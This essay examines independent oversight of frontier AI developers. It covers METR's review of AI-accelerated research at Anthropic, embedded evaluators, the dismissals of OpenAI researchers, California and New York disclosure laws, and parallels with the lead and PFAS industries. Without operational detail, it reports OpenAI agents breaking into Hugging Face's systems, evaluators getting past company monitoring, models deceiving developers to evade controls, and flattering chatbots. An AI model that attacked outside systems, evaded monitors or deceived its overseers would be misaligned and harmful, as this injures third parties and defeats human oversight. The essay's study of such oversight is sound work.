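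On 5 November METR published its review of the automated-research section, along with a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The assessment bears directly on Anthropic's statement in the August report that it did not believe its models had reached a threshold it had set for itself. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company planned to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development.

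METR spent about 11 weeks on its review, for which Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and interviews with researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

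It's hard to tell from these numbers whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was, just short of two years of progress in one. But METR's uncertainty is far larger than that gap. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the line already. METR's estimate was for October, so Anthropic could have been right in August even if it had crossed the threshold two months later.

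thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had hardly changed. METR could also include three internal models that were better than anything on sale, and these made the faster pace much clearer.

METR also used a kind of employee evidence it had criticised in May. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5. The increase does not make their estimates more reliable, but this time METR also had benchmark scores, which by one measure had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

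Outsiders can check much less of this than they could in May. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure from the public version, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

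That argument is serious, because a list of the methods that make AI research faster would be useful to every competitor. But a company can make the same argument about almost any detail of how it builds its products. METR was able to publish an alarming conclusion, and McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own. But another scientist who doubts the 80% figure still can't redo the analysis.

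Anthropic invited METR to do this work. The trust that helps oversee the company could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission and published their findings on 26 August.

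The two nonprofits' investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that they ended up spending six days there over three visits. They found gaps in the data and told OpenAI, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. An investigator who didn't know what a complete record should look like could easily have missed those gaps. If the nonprofits had kept to the original two days, they would have had to write their report from partial records.

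OpenAI redacted information that was not public. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

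OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which METR accepts no compensation, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to and free use of their models. METR's donors therefore covered its costs.

METR announced that August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in its latest six months of fundraising. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. METR describes its free use of companies' models as "significant", and if a company withdrew that access, METR would have to pay for it or run fewer tests. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety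 evaluation*. Those ties are reasonable to ask about, but METR's criticism of the February report and its finding that Anthropic's research was accelerating are hard to explain as favours to Anthropic.

#### Attacking the monitors

METR has also tested the systems that companies use to watch their own AI agents. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses.

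These tests show that a determined attacker could get past the monitors, and they identify what the companies need to repair. They can't measure how often the monitors miss dangerous actions by ordinary agents.

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They can watch a model during training and talk to the people who decide how to use it, so they don't have to wait for a finished risk report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

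Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. If an observer were present at an interview, an employee would find it much harder to tell the evaluator something that a manager wanted kept from the evaluator.

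Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about control didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in its current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked.

#### METR's six staff

The next day Anthropic announced that METR had started work on these terms. The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they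 publish about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance.

METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a complaint from METR would draw attention to the missing material. But readers would still have to decide whom to believe. The November assessment shows how much this can matter, although McCandlish said work on the assessment had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

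The six employees can't see customer data, details of the models' architecture, or information covered by attorney-client privilege. The privilege exception could matter because 3M and Meta both claimed privilege for some internal material about their products' harms. If lawyers became involved in an uncomfortable safety study at Anthropic, the evaluators might never see it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used privilege in this way, and every company has ordinary legal advice to protect.

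Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government and banks can't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

Infobae reports that the rest of METR's staff, including those working with Anthropic on other projects, can't see what the six learn. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but if the six misread a piece of evidence, most of the colleagues who would normally catch the mistake won't know about it.

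#### Three tiers

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

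A trial period makes sense for testing whether an evaluator can keep a secret. But the company decides which evaluators move up, after seeing what they wrote while it could still block publication. An evaluator that wanted to move up would have some reason to be careful about its first report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

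#### Accenture

Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty would test its models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as people intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

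Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), and it helps other businesses and governments adopt AI. So even without the fee, a report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of its own clients.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. METR meets it unless free use of models counts as such business.

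Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with paying its own evaluator. It said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that the work was too urgent to wait. The Health Effects Institute has used pooled funding for decades. Accenture's experience with business customers is useful to Anthropic, and Accenture's engineers may well find faults that METR would miss. But until AI has a similar funding arrangement, the public should give more weight to the problems Accenture reports than to its reassurances.

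Accenture's publication rights were still unsettled when Anthropic announced their partnership. In October Anthropic said that METR had more access and more freedom to publish than any of its other evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

#### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has said that developers and evaluators should agree on the scope of a test and what access evaluators will have before it starts, and should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. It wants evaluators to control their findings while companies protect sensitive information. It told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It usually redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

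The value of these promises will depend on the contracts. Reuters saw a contract of the kind AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so how much an evaluator can report will depend on how broadly the contract defines "confidential".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company still depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, for what it called a breach of trust.

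OpenAI's explanation and its employees' fears about speaking up could both be sincere. Companies can legitimately dismiss people who break their rules on confidential information. But an outsider cannot tell from the phrase "breach of trust" which rule the company had in mind, or whether the decision was connected to the researchers' safety work. The staff's fears do not settle this either, since people can be afraid even after a justified dismissal.

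To verify OpenAI's account, an independent reviewer would need to see the evidence against the three researchers, hear their answers, and learn how the company had treated other employees who did similar things. OpenAI's case would be much weaker if it had tolerated the same conduct from others.

The dismissals also matter for the embedded evaluators. OpenAI could give an evaluator full access to its systems and a private room for interviews, and she might still learn little if employees thought they could lose their jobs for talking to her.

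### The White House accord

In late September President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. One was independent evaluation, for which the companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord did not specify how the reviews should work, what the reviewers should see or whether they could publish.

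The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. A company could also comply by hiring a friendly auditor and keeping the results secret. The accord might still have some effect, because executives who signed a public promise next to the president may find it awkward to turn away all evaluators. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, though Amodei had made the same promise more than two weeks before signing.

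### State disclosure laws

California and New York have made some disclosures compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
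| Serious incidents | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Protection for employees | Staff responsible for handling the most serious risks | General state labour law |

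The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far it used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require it to use any.

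SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could cover unreleased models like the three that METR examined at Anthropic. But the company writes the summary, the public has no right to obtain it under the state's open records law, and officials have no independent review like METR's to check it against.

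SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, which can turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. If Anthropic promised in its framework to give METR's evaluators access and then refused, California's attorney general could seek a fine. Anthropic could avoid this by changing the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

#### Which incidents count

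SB 53 requires developers to report only certain serious incidents. These are death or injury caused by a stolen model or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be a difficult case if it injured nobody. The company would have to decide whether its agents had deceived it in the way the law describes, and whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. Chemical companies make a similar initial judgement under section 8(e) of TSCA, as 3M did with its PFAS results in 1978.

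New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline would get information to officials sooner, which could matter a great deal if an AI agent were still attacking other companies. It is also more likely to produce an incomplete report. METR and Redwood needed three visits to get a reasonably full set of transcripts from OpenAI, so investigations should continue after the first notice.

Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish under SB 53. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, which gives the state a chance to examine a disputed redaction. Readers of METR's November assessment have no such protection, because SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish it.

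#### Whom the laws protect

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer can't punish such an employee for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who makes one.

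SB 53's protection for employees covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. A safety researcher at OpenAI who told an embedded evaluator that she thought a model was dangerous would therefore need protection from something other than SB 53.

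An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate and independent reason. OpenAI would therefore have to support a stated reason such as "breach of trust" with evidence.

These provisions do not cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, even though one of them might be the first to notice a problem. Older laws against retaliation may protect them to some extent. New York relies on its general labour law, which protects workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

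## How far in-house AI safety research resembles company-controlled toxicology

Critics have compared AI companies with the makers of cigarettes, asbestos, PFAS and leaded gasoline. The tobacco comparison has the most evidence. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) listed four things cigarette companies gained by funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over the universities' decisions, influence over research questions, and friendly academics who could speak for them. They then looked for signs that large technology companies were gaining the same things.

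The best evidence in "The Grey Hoodie Project" is a count of academics with financial ties to technology companies. The paper checked the websites and CVs of computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 companies. Of the 49 who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015, 33 gave enough information about their funding. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies, and 32 (97%) had some financial tie, which could be as slight as an internship or a doctoral fellowship years earlier.

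Later writers have repeated these figures without the qualifications. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) applies the 97% figure to all ethics faculty at the universities studied. The true share could be anywhere from 65% to 98%, depending on how many of the 16 academics with unknown funding had a tie. Casper and colleagues write that the "large majority" of academic computer scientists have taken money from these companies or worked for them. Abdalla and Abdalla could confirm this for only 47% of the computer scientists on their list, which covered only elite universities.

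The companies also don't seem to have singled out ethicists. Among AI researchers in general, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received a grant or award, the same 58% as among the ethicists. Unlike Barnes and Bero's work on reviews of passive smoking, the study counted ties without comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded academics. Such a comparison would be nearly impossible under the broad definition of a tie, because only one of the 33 ethicists had none. Kehoe had a similar problem when he looked for people without lead in their blood.

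Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't show that the tech companies meant to influence anyone, and point out that the cigarette companies' intentions became clear only through lawsuits. They also say that they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because academics who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research. That is a reason to assess their evidence separately from the tobacco comparison.

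### Other versions of the comparison

Casper and colleagues focus mainly on the burden of proof. They argue that calls to wait for more evidence before regulating AI resemble what tobacco and fossil fuel companies said to delay regulation. One example is a 2024 article by 17 academics who wanted a high standard of evidence for the most restrictive AI policies. Five of them had company positions that the article did not mention. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name those affiliations.

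That was poor disclosure, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. They propose separating rules about what companies may build from rules about what they must record and report. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner. The history of leaded gasoline supports their proposal. The 1926 committee lacked the evidence to justify a ban, but it asked for continued public research, which would have cost Ethyl very little.

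Bak-Coleman and colleagues have stronger evidence of companies affecting results, though most of it comes from social media. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during its collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election. These measures reduced the amount of such content while the academics were studying its effects, and the researchers did not disclose this when they first published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it to fitting filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The study had outside academics and a preregistered plan, but neither could protect it from Meta's changes to the product partway through.

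The chemical comparisons are less developed. Lauren Weinstein likened generative AI to tetraethyl lead in *AI and Gasoline* (2026), a short post to a privacy mailing list. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* uses PFAS to argue that some harms from AI may accumulate slowly, in people who will never be able to show what caused them. The essay calls the comparison imperfect, since a chemical stays the same while a small change to a model can alter how safe it is.

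Lead is a better comparison than tobacco in one important way, because it doesn't require anyone to assume that AI companies are lying, only that they have a great deal of control over the evidence. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, cigarette companies privately accepted the evidence on lung cancer while publicly disputing it. Kehoe may well have believed what he told the Senate about lead.

### Lead, PFAS and AI side by side

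| | Lead, 1926 to 1966 | PFAS, 1961 to about 2000 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for the work | Ethyl and other companies paid for most of it | 3M and DuPont paid for their own studies | Developers pay their own teams, while governments and donors pay many outsiders |
| Choosing the question | Kehoe, largely guided by his sponsors' needs | Company managers | Developers for their staff, outsiders for themselves |
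| Owning the data | Kehoe's laboratory held it | The companies | Developers hold the training and usage records |
| Approving publication | Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director | Company managers and lawyers | Developers for their staff, with varying rights over evaluators' reports |
| Controlling the material | Little control, since lead was in everyone's air and blood | Little control once the chemicals had spread, but outsiders did not know what to look for | Almost complete for unreleased models, none over copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded |
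| Compelled disclosure | No general federal duty until 1976 | TSCA section 8(e) from the late 1970s, and later lawsuits | New state laws on catastrophic risks, and lawsuits over harm to users |
| Can outsiders repeat the work? | Yes, with a clean enough laboratory | Yes for blood tests, once they could identify the chemicals | Often for public models, seldom for internal tests and usage studies |

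AI companies control less of the funding for safety research than the lead industry did for research on lead. Kehoe could claim that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead, but no AI developer could say the same about AI safety. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute don't need developers' money to operate, and universities publish more safety papers than the companies do.

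AI developers have much more control over their material than lead and PFAS manufacturers had. Lead and PFAS spread beyond the factories, so Patterson could find lead in ice and Donald Taves could find a strange fluorine compound in his own blood without asking anyone's permission. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and before its release, outsiders can't test it without the developer's permission.

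AI developers also find it harder to stay ignorant of harms than chemical companies did. A chemical company could choose not to test its product on rats, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies routinely collect data on their users. A developer may therefore have the raw evidence of a harm years before anyone analyses it. This makes it more useful to demand a developer's records than it would have been to demand those of a chemical company that had never run the tests.

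### Do AI companies neglect diffuse harms, as Ethyl did?

Ethyl had strong reasons to stop its workers from dying, because the deaths of 1924 had led to bans and a halt in sales. It had much less reason to look for subtle damage from exhaust, since the people who breathed it could not trace an illness to a gasoline company.

If AI companies behave in the same way, their safety research should focus on faults that lose customers or delay a release, and neglect the harm a product does when it works as intended. Their publications fit this fairly well. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, with very little on what happens to people who use the products. Alignment work that makes a model follow instructions improves safety, but it also helps the company sell the model.

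Research on biological weapons doesn't fit the parallel. Developers do this work even though customers lose nothing if a model could help somebody else make a weapon, and filters that block requests for such help can get in the way of legitimate biologists. Someone who believes in the parallel could answer that one attack traced to a model might close the company, much as the worker deaths threatened Ethyl. That's reasonable, but the claim then becomes that companies prefer to study harms that are sudden and easy to trace to them, whether or not the product is faulty, and neglect those that are gradual and hard to trace.

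Suppose a hiring tool rejects 50 of every 100 qualified applicants from most groups, but 52 of every 100 from one group. If a million qualified people from that group apply, the bias wrongly denies 20,000 of them a chance at a job. But for any one rejected applicant, there is only about a 4% chance (2 in 52) that the bias made the difference. Because she can't trace her rejection to the bias, she can't win a lawsuit, so the company has little to fear from her and little reason to investigate.

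OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning is consistent with the revised claim. The company published it two months after a family sued over their son's death, when the harm had already been linked to a specific person. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit prompted the estimate.

There are also explanations unrelated to profit. University researchers, too, publish little on high-stakes uses of AI. Casper and colleagues argue that researchers neglect some harms simply because those harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. For example, training a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people is fairly easy, but models trained this way still show subtler biases in how they describe different groups.

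Several things would count against the revised claim:

- A developer studies emotional dependence or bias over several years, before anyone sues, and publishes the results whatever they are.
- It then changes a popular feature because of those results, and loses money by doing so.
- Independent researchers get full access to usage records and still neglect the same subjects, which would suggest that habit or difficulty is to blame.

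A breakdown of each company's safety spending by type of harm would test the parallel with lead more directly, but Anthropic's figure of 6% of research computing power doesn't include one. The parallel is plausible for what companies publish, but whether it holds for what they study will remain untested until a developer releases such a breakdown.

### Executives who warn about their own products

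The clearest difference between the industries seems to be that cigarette companies responded to bad news by asking for more research, whereas several AI executives have said that their technology could be catastrophic. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that these warnings serve the same end in a different way. He says that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He notes that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them stopped. Hiscott gives a similar explanation, which she calls cynical.

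Neither of them can show what the executives were thinking. Carrying on after the call for a moratorium is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals, so even a sincere executive might have continued. OpenAI's founders were also talking about the dangers in 2015, when they had no product to protect. And telling governments that your product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation.

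Still, a company that is frank about one danger can be evasive about another. In 1925 the lead companies admitted that making TEL had killed people but denied that exhaust was a hazard. Kayser-Bril gives a modern example from March 2026 litigation, in which experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. A company's warnings about catastrophe are therefore weak evidence of how open it will be about harms to its current users.

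### Staff who speak up

People who work on AI safety complain publicly and quickly. By contrast, Jim Johnson of 3M knew for about twenty years that PFOS was in the general public's blood before he arranged for someone else to find it. In October 2026, two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired gave their side of the story within days. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak believed they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that the three had violated its policies on sensitive company information, and it disputed Balesni's account.

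This difference makes a secret on the scale of 3M's harder to keep. But a worried employee can usually share only a general concern. Balesni wrote that fear of speaking up could lead OpenAI to "cut corners on safety behind closed doors", but he did not say which tests the company might skip. Richard Purdy's resignation letter was more useful to the EPA because it explained what 3M had left out about the eaglets.

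Balesni also said that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that fear spreads, AI staff may behave more like Johnson, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

### Research that needs the company's resources

Some questions about AI are hard to study without a developer's computers, records or unreleased models, so a blanket refusal to work with developers would leave many of them unanswered. The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but the study also stresses the value of the companies' usage data and skilled researchers. One participant thought companies doing risky research should become more academic.

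Even when researchers need a company's data, the company doesn't need to control their conclusions. Harvard's air pollution records were confidential, but the Health Effects Institute arranged for an independent team to check them. Abdalla and Abdalla write that academics currently have to accept a conflict of interest to study a system that a company protects as a trade secret. They think legislation could force companies to give access to academics who have no ties to the companies.

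### Safety work that improves the product

3M could not have fixed PFOS and kept selling it, because the chemical stability that made it useful also made it persist in people's blood. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that asbestos and fossil fuel companies similarly had no remedy that would have preserved their profits. An AI developer can often retrain a model or add a filter and keep selling it, so it has less reason to hide many of the model's faults and a good reason to look for them.

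This is probably the strongest objection to the comparison, and it applies to much of what in-house teams do, but not to harms that come from something customers like. A chatbot's flattery may be what keeps its users subscribed, and so may a manner so pleasant that they neglect their friends. Fixing that could cost the company money, which puts it much closer to 3M's position.

### The cases that nobody hears about

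The famous chemical cases can't show how often companies conceal things, because historians know about most of them through lawsuits that exposed concealment.

Suppose 100 companies each discover a serious hazard, 20 of them hide it, and lawsuits expose half of those 20. Historians then have ten cases, all involving concealment. They would also have ten such cases if 80 companies hid their findings and lawsuits exposed one in eight, even though concealment would be four times as common.

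*INDRA* (2026) describes an AI system for searching the archives of the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries, built with Anthropic's Claude but without Anthropic's money or help. The system should make these documents much easier to use, but it can't find documents that were never released, and many documents of this kind are public only because somebody sued.

The EPA's 1991 amnesty is better evidence because it was open to chemical companies in general, not just those in court. More than 100 companies sent in studies, so unreported results went well beyond a few notorious firms. We can't calculate a rate of concealment, however, without knowing how many companies had nothing to report.

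Most of AI companies' internal records are closed, so the lack of a known scandal like 3M's is weak evidence that they haven't buried important results. 3M's monkey studies took 22 years to reach the EPA. If an AI company had buried an equally important result in 2024, and it took as long to come out, the public would learn of it in 2046.

Leaks can't fill the gap either, because employees leak the documents that alarm them, which gives leaks the same bias as lawsuits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that the documents leaked from technology companies probably indicate a much larger volume of suppressed research, and they may be right. An amnesty for unpublished safety results, modelled on the EPA's, would give a fairer picture than leaks do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest a stronger measure, a law requiring companies to release internal research after a set period. They recognise that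 companies might then do less research, which is Wagner's old objection to disclosure laws. Failing that, they would make companies disclose which experiments they ran, even if the results stay private.

### Which remedies would work for AI

Registration would work best for studies of users, which resemble clinical trials in having a question, a group of people and a planned measurement. A public entry would show that a study existed even if the company never published it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose combining registration with approval by an independent ethics board, which journals often don't require of companies. Registering every test of a model would be much harder because developers run so many tests and keep changing the model.

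A body like the C8 Science Panel could measure chatbot users' exposure from the conversations a company has kept, whereas the original panel had to estimate how much PFOA each resident had drunk. It would struggle to find people to compare the users with. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers have trouble finding anyone unfamiliar with popular social media platforms, and chatbots may soon present the same problem.

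All these remedies also depend on the quality of the tests, because an independent evaluator using a poor test will still get unreliable results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings in which researchers test a model.

#### Letting somebody else choose the assessor

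In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that the leading AI companies pay into a single fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used, $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They say this is in the same range as the average audit fee at a large listed American company.

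Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Under a pooled funding system, an assessor who criticised one developer wouldn't lose that developer's business. Koivula and Tlaie also want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, assessors to rotate between companies, and a protected channel for reporting interference.

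Pooled funding removes an assessor's dependence on one company, but not on the industry. Cigarette companies pooled their money in the Council for Tobacco Research, which had distinguished scientific advisers but spent most of its funding on research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. According to the studies that Abdalla and Abdalla cite, lawyers often decided what to fund and refused proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous. The Health Effects Institute avoided this largely because the government shared the cost and neither the government nor the industry could pick the scientists.

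In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in committing over $10 million to a pooled AI Safety Fund, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported that an outside body, the Meridian Institute, would award the grants with advice from a committee that included representatives of AI companies. Such advice may be acceptable for general research, but if the fund were choosing who examines a particular company's model, nobody from that company should have a say.

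An assessment fund would also need rules on assessors' conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing several from finance, including public registers of conflicts, waiting periods before people move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling the company other services. A strict limit on other business might rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic. The paper also notes that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it, so a complete ban on financial ties could exclude some of the best-qualified assessors.

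Donations from AI company employees are harder to judge. AVERI, an institute that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, has accepted money from employees of leading AI companies, while METR refuses it. Brundage describes these donors as people who want more accountability, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Even if they do, their wealth may depend on the companies' success.

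Finally, a developer could pay its full share into the fund and still refuse to show the fund's assessor an unreleased model. Members would therefore have to promise to admit any assessor the fund selects, on access and publication terms set in advance. Companies might agree to this if they got something they needed in return. Brundage thinks insurers could apply pressure by requiring an independent evaluation before they cover an AI developer or a business that relies heavily on its models.
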